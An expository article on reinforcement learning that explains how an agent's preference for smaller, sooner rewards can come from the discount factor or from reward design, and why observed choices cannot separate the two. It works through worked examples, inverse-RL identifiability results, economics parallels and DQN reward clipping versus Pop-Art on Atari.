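# Short-horizon preference in reinforcement learning agents: separating discounting from reward magnitude

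## Choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger reward later

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn numerical rewards. In many tasks, the best course of action earns no reward for a while. A program playing a game, for example, may have to pass up a few easy points to reach a stage where points are plentiful. Some programs take the small, immediate reward and miss the larger, later one, which can make them seem short-sighted.

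Reinforcement learning agents usually give a reward less weight the further away it is. An agent that chooses a smaller reward now over a larger one later may be discounting too steeply, which leads it to neglect distant rewards. But an agent that weighs the future heavily can make the same choice if its designers did not make the later reward large enough to justify the wait. These two faults need different fixes, and telling them apart starts with fairly simple arithmetic.

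### Agent, reward and return

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) sets out the standard vocabulary, mostly in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learning program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and the agent selects an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state.

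The designer chooses an agent's rewards, and the numbers need not match any quantity in the world. For instance, researchers often give a robot −1 for every step it spends in a maze so that it learns to leave quickly. A game may award 400 points for one feat and 10 for another, but the agent learns from whatever rewards the designer's specification converts those points into.

The agent's objective is to maximize the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards. A reward r delayed by t steps contributes r·γ^t to the return, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and textbooks call the agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action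 and then following the policy. An optimal policy always selects an action with the highest value.

One reason for discounting is that some tasks never end. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step of such a task adds up to infinity, but with a discount factor γ below 1, the sum is 1/(1−γ). This sum is also the usual measure of an agent's effective horizon, or how far ahead it looks, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) compared discount factors from 0.5 to 0.998, spaced so that the effective horizon roughly doubled each time, from 2 steps to 512.

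The effective horizon is only a rule of thumb. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and other papers define the horizon differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* puts it at the point where half of the total weight has passed, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it where only a chosen fraction of the weight remains, which is 299 steps for a fraction of 5 per cent at the same γ. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) instead uses the same name for an exponent in a bound on how many samples learning requires.

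### The indifference condition

Suppose the sooner option pays r_S after d_S steps and the later option pays r_L after d_L steps. Both rewards are positive, and nothing else differs between the two branches. The agent takes the sooner option when

r_S·γ^(d_S) > r_L·γ^(d_L), or equivalently γ^(d_L − d_S) < r_S/r_L.

The agent is indifferent when the two sides are equal. The second form depends only on the difference between the delays, so adding the same wait to both options never changes the choice, whereas under hyperbolic discounting it can. The choice depends on γ and the rewards only through the product (r_L/r_S)·γ^(d_L − d_S). One observed choice therefore shows whether this product is above or below 1, but not whether the reward ratio or the discounting is responsible.

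An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps is indifferent when γ^10 = 1/2, which gives γ ≈ 0.933.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Return from 2 after ten steps | Choice against 1 now | Smallest later reward worth a ten-step wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.21 | sooner | 9.31 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.70 | sooner | 2.87 |
| 0.933 | 15 | 1.00 | indifferent | 2.00 |
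| 0.95 | 20 | 1.20 | later | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.81 | later | 1.106 |

In the last row, the agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon ten times as long as the wait, yet it takes the later reward only if that reward is at least 1.106 times the sooner one. If the later reward is 1.05 times the sooner one, the agent takes the sooner one. Few people would call γ = 0.99 short-sighted. The agent makes this choice because a 5 per cent premium is too small to offset ten steps of discounting at 1 per cent each.

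Samiei and colleagues built two small environments that show the same switch. In one, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 10 or right for a reward of 200 four steps later. They report that the policy changes at γ = 0.5, based on a table that varies γ in steps of 0.1. The formula gives a more exact value of 0.473.

Their other fork shows that an agent can choose a near reward without discounting heavily. The left branch again pays 10 at once, but the right branch pays 50 after one step and then takes 50 away a step later. An agent with γ below about 0.28 goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily. An agent with γ above about 0.72 also goes left, because it gives nearly full weight to the later loss. Only agents with γ between these values go right.

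The same calculation applies to streams of reward. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can stay where it is and receive a tiny reward ε at every step forever, or walk H steps without reward to a place that yields 1 at every step forever. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1−γ), so staying is better exactly when ε > γ^H. If ε is 0.01 and the walk takes 100 steps, an agent with γ below about 0.955 stays where it is, even though the reward per step is a hundred times larger at the far place.

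### What a larger reward can mean

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy, though it may affect how easily an agent learns it. The factor cancels in the indifference condition, so choosing between 1 now and 2 later is the same problem as choosing between 1,000 now and 2,000 later. This also holds for whole tasks, because the return is a sum of rewards and scales with them. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states this result for ordinary optimal control, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it for the set of optimal policies. Small rewards therefore cannot explain why an optimal agent chooses the sooner option, unless they are small relative to something else.

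The agent's choice depends on the ratio between the rewards, which a nonlinear transformation will change. If the designer feeds the agent the square roots of the nominal amounts, 1 against 2 becomes 1 against 1.41, and the discount factor above which the agent waits rises from γ = 0.933 to 0.966. Clipping caps every reward at a maximum. With a cap of 1, both options give a reward of 1, so the agent takes the earlier one at any γ below 1.

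Adding the same constant to both payoffs can change the agent's choice. If 10 is added to each, the choice is between 11 now and 12 after ten steps. The agent with γ = 0.99, which previously waited, now takes the 11, because 12 after ten steps is worth only 10.85. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step instead has an effect that depends on whether the task can end. In a task that never ends, it raises the value of every state by c/(1−γ) and so changes no choice, a result that *Finite Markov Decision Processes* leaves as an exercise. In a task that can end, the constant rewards the agent for each step it stays in the task, or penalizes it if c is negative. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an exact version of this for a model in which some actions raise the chance of termination. In that model, a constant shift adds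 only a term that depends on the probability of survival.

### Survival, and objectives without discounting

γ need not stand for impatience. Imagine an agent that gives all rewards equal weight but faces, at every step, a probability 1−γ that the whole process stops for good. Its chance of lasting t steps is γ^t, so its expected total reward is the same sum as the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the identity, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) offers the example of a robot that can break down. Under this reading the 0.933 of the basic case is easy to grasp: the agent has an even chance of lasting ten steps, and an even chance of 2 is worth 1. The average lifetime is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is the effective horizon again. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple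 Horizons* (2019) writes the same relation as γ = e^(−λ), where λ is a known and constant hazard rate.

This reading fits only where such a risk exists and stays constant. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single γ can misdescribe a process whose end depends on the state or on the agent's actions. They also note that many environments have no inherent discounting. In those environments, the designer adds γ to keep sums finite or to make learning easier, which Dewanto and Gallagher call "artificial" discounting.

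Designers can also use objectives without γ. A finite-horizon objective adds up rewards at full weight for a fixed number of steps and ignores everything afterwards. In the basic case, an agent whose horizon includes the tenth step waits for the 2, while an agent with a shorter horizon takes the 1, even if the later reward is a million. An average-reward objective maximises reward per step over the long run. A single reward has no effect on that average, so the two options in the basic case tie. If the choice recurs, however, waiting delays later rewards. An agent that can collect 1 every step or 2 every eleven steps gets more reward per step from the sooner option, even without discounting.

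*Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives an example in which each of these objectives favours a different action. Three actions lead, after successively longer waits, to streams of 2, 10 and 11 per step. A five-step window favours the stream of 2, which earns 6 while the others earn nothing. Discounting at γ = 0.9 favours the stream of 10, by 59.0 to 58.5 over the stream of 11. The average-reward objective favours the stream of 11. Because the stream of 11 begins one step later than the stream of 10, the indifference condition puts their discounted values equal at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. The two are nearly tied at 0.9 because it is just below that point, above which the stream of 11 is worth more.

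### Three things called "the horizon"

An agent's "short horizon" may refer to the γ used in training, the γ inferred from its choices, or the patience its designer wanted, all of which can differ.

The γ used in training would ideally come from the task, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, but practitioners often lower it to make agents built on neural networks perform more stably, even when the objective includes no discounting. So a γ of 0.99 in a configuration file is weak evidence that anyone wanted later rewards to count for less.

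The implied discount factor is an observer's estimate, and it can be wrong if the observer misjudges the rewards. Suppose a designer trains an agent with γ = 0.95, using the square roots of nominal amounts as rewards. Offered a nominal 1 now or 2 after ten steps, the agent compares 1 with √2 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.85 and takes the sooner option. An observer who assumes the nominal amounts are the rewards will do the arithmetic correctly but wrongly conclude that γ is below 0.933.

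The designer's intended trade-off is the choice that the designer would endorse on reflection. A designer who would wait ten steps for any gain of 5 per cent in effect intends a γ of at least 0.995, even if the code sets a different value. Research practice has a similar gap between the objective used in training and the one used in evaluation. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) notes that agents for the Atari games benchmark train on a discounted return while papers report their undiscounted scores, and he asks authors to state the training γ and the evaluation γ separately. He adds that the optimal policy depends on γ, so it is unclear which of two policies trained with different discount factors is "better".

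The intended trade-off may not correspond to any discount factor γ. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down but not climb. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes that switch between paths have their own utilities. These utilities look rational, but no three-state model with a fixed γ reproduces them.

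### Why the diagnosis matters

If an agent keeps taking the sooner option, the natural first fix is to raise γ, which works if γ is the cause. But if the reward specification gives the later outcome a smaller reward than the sooner one, no γ up to 1 will make the agent wait. If the later reward is 1.05, the sooner reward is 1, and the delay is ten steps, γ has to exceed about 0.995. This means an effective horizon of about 200 steps to make the agent wait ten, and the new γ affects every other decision the agent makes.

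Denis's definition of a myopic γ has the same limit. He calls γ myopic if it is below the threshold from which one policy stays optimal as γ rises to 1. The threshold is 0.933 in the basic case, but it depends on the rewards. If the later reward is 0.9 instead of 2, the sooner option is best at every γ, so no γ counts as myopic, even if the designer wanted the later outcome. Faulty rewards do occur in practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight sanity checks to 19 publications and found several prevalent patterns of problematic design.

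A higher γ also has drawbacks. In a foraging task, Samiei and colleagues got the best results with effective horizons of about 16 steps when rewards were close together and 32 when they were scattered. Both were well short of the longest horizons they tried. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that larger discount factors made long-horizon planning easier but learning less stable. By one of the paper's measures, the most effective approach was to leave γ at 0.99 and shift the reward instead.

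Raising the reward when γ is the cause tends to hide the problem. An agent with γ = 0.9 will not give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 2 in ten steps, but it will for a reward of 3, which has a discounted value of 1.05. The designer who makes that change sees the right choice and may stop looking for the cause. If the reward of 3 is instead twenty steps away, its discounted value is 0.36, and the agent again takes the smaller reward. The change also distorts choices between outcomes at the same delay. The agent now prefers a 40 per cent chance of the larger reward to a certain reward of 1, because raising that reward from 2 to 3 raised the gamble's expected value from 0.8 to 1.2.

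A low γ can cancel the effect of changing an agent's objective. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values information. In two environments that call for several observations before acting, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9 because discounting cut the effective horizon below the number of observations they needed. At γ = 0.99, the success rate of the agent that valued information was 7 percentage points higher in one environment and 22 higher in the other. A test at γ = 0.9 alone would have missed this difference.

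## Why observed choices alone cannot separate discounting from reward

One choice shows only which option has the higher discounted value. When an agent chooses partly at random, as many do, the frequencies of its choices also show how far apart the two values are. An observer with enough data can measure that gap exactly and still not know whether the discount factor or the reward produced it.

### Two explanations of one behaviour

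Suppose the sooner option pays 1 at once and the later option pays L after ten steps. The agent chooses by softmax, a rule that makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value divided by a "temperature". At a temperature of 1, the probability of choosing the sooner option is

1 / (1 + e^(L·γ^10 − 1)).

An agent with γ = 0.9 and L = 2 values the later option at 2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.697 and takes the sooner one 57.5 per cent of the time. An agent with γ = 0.99 and L = 0.771 also values the later option at 0.697, so it takes the sooner one just as often. More observations would give a more precise estimate of this rate, but they would not distinguish the two agents. Any γ above 0 produces the same rate if L equals 0.697/γ^10, which is 6.49 at γ = 0.8 and 1.16 at γ = 0.95.

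Raising γ makes only the first agent prefer the later option. With a γ of 0.99, it chooses that option 69 per cent of the time. The second agent already has a γ of 0.99, and when it is raised to 1, the agent still chooses the sooner option 55.7 per cent of the time, down from 57.5 per cent.

### A reward function for every discount factor

The same ambiguity exists in much larger problems. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) determined exactly how much of the reward function that behaviour leaves undetermined. Their agent maximises its discounted rewards plus a bonus for randomness, equal to a constant λ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy is a softmax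 over action values with temperature λ, so every action has some chance of being selected.

Their Theorem 1 starts from a fixed policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Pick any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function f then makes π the optimal policy and v its value function:

f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s,a)·v(s′).

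Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so the sum over all possible next states is the expected value of the next state.

The formula comes from rearranging the softmax policy. For this kind of agent, λ·log π(a|s) equals the action's value minus the state's value. The action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Substituting this second expression into the first and solving for the reward gives f.

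The remaining step is to prove that v, which the observer picked arbitrarily, is the value function of the resulting problem. Cao and colleagues show that the smallest difference between the true value function and v in any state is at least γ times itself, and that the largest is at most γ times itself. When γ is below 1, the smallest difference therefore cannot be negative and the largest cannot be positive, so the difference is zero in every state.

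Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 free numbers, the values v, one per state. The discount factor is a further unknown, since the theorem holds at every γ.

In the most extreme case, γ = 0, the formula becomes f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s). The term v(s) adds the same amount to every action in a state, so it does not affect the choice. In the ten-step example, the logarithms of 0.575 and 0.425 are −0.553 and −0.856, and adding 1.553 to both gives rewards of 1 and 0.697. An agent that ignores the future, and receives 0.697 when it sets out towards the later option, therefore chooses exactly as the other two agents do. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained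 in this way by a fully short-sighted agent. Cao and colleagues add that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic agent, because they treat an action's probability as a function of its immediate reward alone.

A designer could fairly object that the agent gets nothing when it sets out and is rewarded only on arrival. That objection brings in outside knowledge about where the rewards are, and such knowledge can help. But it has to be the right knowledge. Suppose we know only that rewards depend on the state and never on the action. Cao and colleagues show that a policy fits some reward function of this type exactly when some v satisfies

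λ·Δlog π(a) = γ·ΔT(a)·v for every action a,

where Δ means the difference between action a and a fixed reference action. At γ = 0 the right-hand side vanishes, so the fully short-sighted explanation fails unless the agent takes all actions equally often. Every other discount factor survives. If v solves the equation at γ = 0.9, then v multiplied by 0.9/0.99 solves it at γ = 0.99, and yields a different state-based reward function that fits the same policy.

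Choices reveal even less when an agent never chooses at random, because they show which action is best but not by how much. A reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action makes the observed policy optimal at every γ. A constant reward does too, because it makes every policy optimal.

### Potential-based shaping

Part of this freedom was known by 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell described a change to the rewards that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Cao and colleagues use this change to interpret their own theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

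If γ = 0.99 and state X has a potential of 1,000 while all other states have a potential of 0, the agent receives an extra 990 for entering X and loses 1,000 when it leaves a step later. Discounted by one step, the loss is worth 990, so the two cancel. Along a longer path, the potentials of all the states in between cancel in the same way, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot change.

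The term v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s,a)·v(s′) in Theorem 1 is a shaping term of this kind, with −v as the potential. So at a fixed γ, all reward functions that fit a given softmax policy are shaped versions of one another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this to rewards that also depend on the next state. Two such reward functions produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and by a redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states that keeps the action's expected reward unchanged.

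Shaping explains why many rewards remain possible once γ is fixed. It does not by itself explain the ambiguity in γ, because the cancellation works at only one γ. The same paper also proves that the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless under strict conditions. If the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses, including its γ, and applies the inferred reward in the same environment with the same γ, then every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies identically. That is enough for an observer who only wants to imitate the agent, but repairing the agent means changing its rewards or discount factor, which requires knowing which of the possible explanations is true.

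### The parallel result in economics

Economists reached a similar conclusion earlier, while studying how people and firms choose repeatedly among a few options. In their "dynamic discrete choice" models, each option has a payoff that the researcher wants to learn, plus a random component that only the chooser sees. Under the usual assumption about that component, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule, so the algebra is close to that of Cao and colleagues.

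Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choice data cannot identify the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models without further restrictions. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives a version of the proof. Once the researcher sets the payoff of one reference option to zero in every state, each discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 has exactly one set of payoffs for the other options that reproduces the data.

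This fits the earlier count of unknowns. Setting the reference payoff in each of 10 states fixes the 10 free numbers in Cao and colleagues' problem and leaves only the discount factor undetermined, so choices cannot rule out any value of it.

According to Abbring and Daljord, researchers who cannot separate discounting from reward usually assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, often without an economic justification. In *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) count this difficulty among the problems that models of competing firms share with other models of forward-looking agents.

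### Comparing equal payoffs with different futures

Economists can separate discounting from reward by comparing two situations in which the immediate payoff is the same but the future is different. If behaviour differs between the two, the future must be the reason, and the size of the difference gives information about the discount factor. The assumption that the immediate payoffs are equal is called an exclusion restriction.

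Abbring and Daljord take an example from a 2015 study of American prescription drug insurance by Finkelstein and colleagues. Patients paid 25 per cent of further costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Late in the year, a patient well below $2,510 and another just short of it pay the same price for the same drug. The restriction assumes that the drug also does them the same amount of good. Only the second patient is about to face the full price. A myopic patient would cut back only after reaching the threshold, while a forward-looking one would start before it.

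In an invented example, an agent can continue or stop for good with a reward of 0. Continuing gives the same unknown reward in states A and B. It leads from A to a state where the agent stops 20 per cent of the time, and from B to a state where the agent stops 50 per cent of the time. Under softmax at temperature 1, the value of a state relative to stopping there is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of stopping. The two next states therefore have values of 1.609 and 0.693. The observer can calculate this difference of 0.916 without knowing any of the rewards for continuing.

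The unknown payoff cancels, so the log-odds of continuing must then be higher at A than at B by γ × 0.916. Suppose the agent continues half the time at B. Then γ is 0 if it also continues half the time at A, 0.5 if it continues 61.3 per cent of the time at A, and 0.9 if it continues 69.5 per cent of the time at A.

### Why several discount factors may remain

That example was easy because stopping ended everything, so the value of the future did not itself depend on γ. Usually the reference option leads on to further choices, and γ then enters the calculation twice. It sets the weight of the next step, and it also affects how much the next step is worth, since that depends on everything that follows. When the comparison involves the same action in two states, Abbring and Daljord's condition has the form

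observed difference in log-odds = γ·D·(m + γQm + γ²Q²m + …).

The list m holds, for each state, minus the logarithm of the probability of the reference option. The matrix Q holds the transition probabilities under that option. D describes how much more the action, compared with the reference option, shifts the next state in one situation than in the other. The observer can estimate all of these from data, so γ is the only unknown. But the right-hand side can equal the observed value at more than one γ.

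Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two options in which the observed difference is 0.04, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 are consistent with it. The observed difference equals γ times the difference in value between the two futures, which is about 0.118 when γ = 0.34 and about 0.042 when γ = 0.95. These values of γ correspond to effective horizons of about 1.5 and 20 steps, so even a valid exclusion restriction can leave open whether an agent is short-sighted.

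The set of solutions is still far smaller than the range from 0 to 1. Unless the curve is flat, it can meet the observed level only at isolated points, and infinitely many of these could accumulate only near γ = 1. A researcher who can rule out all values of γ above some bound less than 1 is therefore left with finitely many solutions. The curve cannot be flat if the two situations produce different odds, or if next-step prospects differ in a way that would matter even to an agent with γ close to 0.

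In some problems, only one discount factor fits the observed choices. If repeating the reference option for ρ steps removes all effects of the first choice, at most ρ discount factors fit, so the value is unique when one step is enough. Rust's study of a manager who decided when to replace bus engines has this structure, because a new engine resets the mileage to zero. The restriction would also require buses to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord acknowledge is questionable in this case. When a problem has a deadline, only immediate payoffs matter in the final period, so they can be inferred directly from choices. If payoffs stay the same over time, comparing choices in that period with those in the period before leaves at most one discount factor.

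All this depends on assumptions that cannot be fully checked from the choices. Sometimes no discount factor satisfies the condition, which tells the researcher that something in the model is false, but a false restriction can also produce a wrong answer. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang in which dropping nearly all assumptions about the distribution of the random component makes every discount factor consistent with the choices again. A designer who builds the environment has an advantage over an economist because she can deliberately give two states the same reward but different futures.

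### Recovering the reward from known discount factors

Abbring and Daljord make an assumption about payoffs to recover an unknown discount factor. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 2 does the opposite, recovering an unknown reward function from the policies of two agents that share it but discount differently. The observer must already know both discount factors, so the theorem cannot be used to measure γ.

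The second agent helps because the same rewards must be consistent with two policies. Subtracting one agent's equations from the other's removes the rewards and leaves only the two value functions unknown. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 equations in 20 unknowns. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next, the equations either determine the reward function up to an added constant or have no solution, in which case no shared reward function exists. The constant doesn't affect the agents' choices in a task that never ends. In practice, if the discount factors are nearly equal, the two agents' equations are almost the same, and small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

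The observer can also vary the environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer who chooses a series of environments and watches the same agent act optimally in each. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first is the choice of units and zero point for the rewards, which experiments cannot settle and do not need to. The second arises because a single environment may not test the differences that matter. They prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities can eliminate the second kind with a small, logarithmically growing number of environments.

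They too treat the discount factor as known. Changing the environment is still useful when the discount factor is unknown. In the ten-step example, the two explanations no longer predict the same choices when the wait is changed to twenty steps.

### Inferring both at once

In most applications, nobody knows the discount factors in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer them together with the reward. It assumes several experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors.

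The assumption of a shared reward function is a strong one. In one example, the decision to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator, they interpret a more aggressive practice as a sign of a smaller discount factor. But a physician who sees more benefit in early removal might do the same, and the assumption rules out that explanation before the analysis begins.

Extra experts help if they all share the same reward function. In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, each new expert adds 40 equations but only 11 unknowns, which are 10 state values and a discount factor. For any guessed set of discount factors, Yao and colleagues can check whether the equations have a solution. If they don't, no shared reward function fits and the guess is wrong. The guess and the resulting reward function may still be wrong even when a solution exists.

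They ran this check on three small test problems, trying discount factors at intervals of 0.01. One of the problems offers a small reward nearby and a large one far away. With two experts in the simplest problem, every pair of discount factors fitted, each with its own reward function, so two experts narrowed down γ no better than one. When they used three experts, only the true set of discount factors fitted in any of the problems.

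These checks used exact policies. Yao and colleagues' practical algorithm for this setting matches behaviour only to within a tolerance, so more discount factors fit. Their other algorithm, based on linear programming, is not guaranteed to recover the true discount factors. In the simplest problem, it estimated the three discount factors at about 0, 0.35 and 1. These estimates ranked the experts correctly but did not match the true values. An earlier version of the algorithm's objective could assign the same discount factor to several experts whose policies differed. A ranking is also of limited use for diagnosing a single agent, because there are no other agents to compare it with.

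Trying to learn more about the agent from the same data can also make the problem worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann about using a single stream of behaviour to learn both a reward function and a model of how the agent chooses. If the learning method selects for overall simplicity, the explanations it admits include degenerate ones that miss the agent's real preferences. Yao and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by fixing the form of the model and leaving only the discount factors open.

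### The cost of assuming the wrong discount factor

Suppose an observer watches the ten-step agent, whose true values are γ = 0.9 and L = 2, but assumes γ = 0.99. The observer infers L = 0.771 and reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly. If both options then become available immediately, the agent takes the option worth 2 over the option worth 1 in 73 per cent of cases, but the observer predicts 44 per cent. Because the observer assumed the wrong discount factor, they are wrong about which outcome the agent prefers.

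Even a small error in γ can make an inferred reward function unreliable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens when someone infers a reward function from an agent with one discount factor and then uses it with another. As long as actions have some effect on what happens next, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to produce the right optimal policy. On the paper's 0-to-1 scale of distance between reward functions, rewards that fit the original behaviour can be 1 apart at the new discount factor, however close the two discount factors are.

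In the shaping example, the gain of 990 for entering state X cancels the loss of 1,000 a step later when γ = 0.99, so the agent's behaviour is the same as without them. At γ = 0.98, the loss is worth only 980 on entry, which leaves a net gain of 10 for passing through X, enough to outweigh the difference between 1 and 2. A potential of a million would leave a net gain of 10,000. Since the original behaviour puts no limit on the potential, no gap between the discount factors is small enough to rule out a change in behaviour.

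These theorems describe the worst case, and a method that favours small or sparse rewards would be unlikely to select one with a potential of a million. Yao and colleagues offer some evidence on how often the problem arises in practice. In their simplest test problem, the behaviour of two experts was consistent with every pair of discount factors. When the researchers applied the resulting reward functions to new tasks, about 40 per cent generalised poorly, although all of them had reproduced both experts' behaviour in the original task.

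## How reward design makes an agent favour near or distant outcomes

An observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot tell whether discounting or reward produced them. The designer is better placed to tell, because she sets γ and can hold it fixed while she changes the reward specification. With γ fixed, some ordinary changes to the rewards switch an agent from the later option to the sooner one, or back again.

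### Clipping and squashing

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can choose between 1 point after one step and 10 points after twenty. The discounted values are 0.99 and 8.18, so the agent waits. If the designer clips every reward at 1, the values become 0.99 and 0.82, and the agent takes the earlier reward.

An observer who assumed that the agent learns from raw points would infer that γ^19 is below 1/10, so that γ is below 0.886 and the effective horizon is less than nine steps. The agent's actual horizon is 100 steps. Raising γ would not correct the agent's choice, because clipping has made the two rewards equal.

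Clipping is the harshest of several transformations a designer might apply to rewards. Squashing functions, such as the square root or the logarithm, compress large rewards without capping them.

| Reward specification | Value of 1 point after one step | Value of 10 points after twenty steps | Choice at γ = 0.99 | Agent waits if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 0.99 | 8.18 | later | 0.886 |
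| Points divided by 10 | 0.099 | 0.818 | later | 0.886 |
| Square root of points | 0.99 | 2.59 | later | 0.941 |
| log(1 + points) | 0.69 | 1.96 | later | 0.937 |
| Points clipped at 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | sooner | no value below 1 |

Only changes that shrink the ratio between the rewards raise the γ an agent needs to wait for the later reward. For instance, at γ = 0.92 an agent would wait for the raw 10 points but not for their square root or logarithm.

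Clipping also shrinks losses. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can gain 1 point after one step but would then lose 10 points after twenty, the trade is worth 0.99 − 8.18 = −7.19 in raw points. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, it is worth 0.99 − 0.82 = 0.17, and the agent accepts. It accepts because the designer's clipping cut the penalty from 10 points to 1, though the choice can look like disregard for distant harm.

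The standard example of clipping is DQN, a neural-network agent that learned in 2015 to play many different Atari video games with the same settings. Point sizes vary widely between games, and large rewards produce large learning updates, so DQN's designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that this does no harm in Pong, where all rewards are already within that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the paper lists a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at up to 1,600, and the clipped agent receives 1 for either. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a ghost twenty steps away is worth 0.82 to that agent, less than the 0.99 for a pellet on the next step. Without clipping, a 1,600-point ghost at that distance would be worth 1,309 and the pellet 25.

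An agent trained with clipped rewards in effect maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. In Pac-Man, eating ten pellets counts ten times as much as eating one ghost. When small rewards are close and large ones take preparation, clipping biases the agent towards the nearby ones.

### What happened when researchers removed clipping

Van Hasselt's group wanted the agent to learn from the real scores without the wildly uneven updates that had led researchers to clip rewards. Their method, Pop-Art, rescales the targets, which are the numbers the network learns to predict. Each target is a reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and the network learns (target − μ)/σ. To recover a value, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. With μ = 4 and σ = 2, a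 target of 8.18 becomes 2.09, and 4 + 2 × 2.09 gives back 8.18.

Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the last layer of the network so that every recovered value stays the same. The agent therefore still maximises the discounted sum of its raw rewards, whereas applying a squashing function to each reward would change that objective.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 Atari games, using an improved version of DQN with γ = 0.99 in both cases. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well on 32 games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester's score, the median difference was only 0.4 points in its favour, but the difference was much larger in some games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964, compared with 2,711 for the agent trained with clipping. In Centipede, the Pop-Art agent scored 49,066, compared with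 5,409 with clipping.

Scores in other games got much worse. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer strategy earned more in the long run, 8,339 points compared with 4,870. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor is partly responsible, since at γ = 0.99 both agents consider only the next dozen or so seconds. The game runs at 60 frames a second and agents of this type usually choose an action every four frames, so a reward twelve seconds away is 180 decisions away and keeps 16 per cent of its weight.

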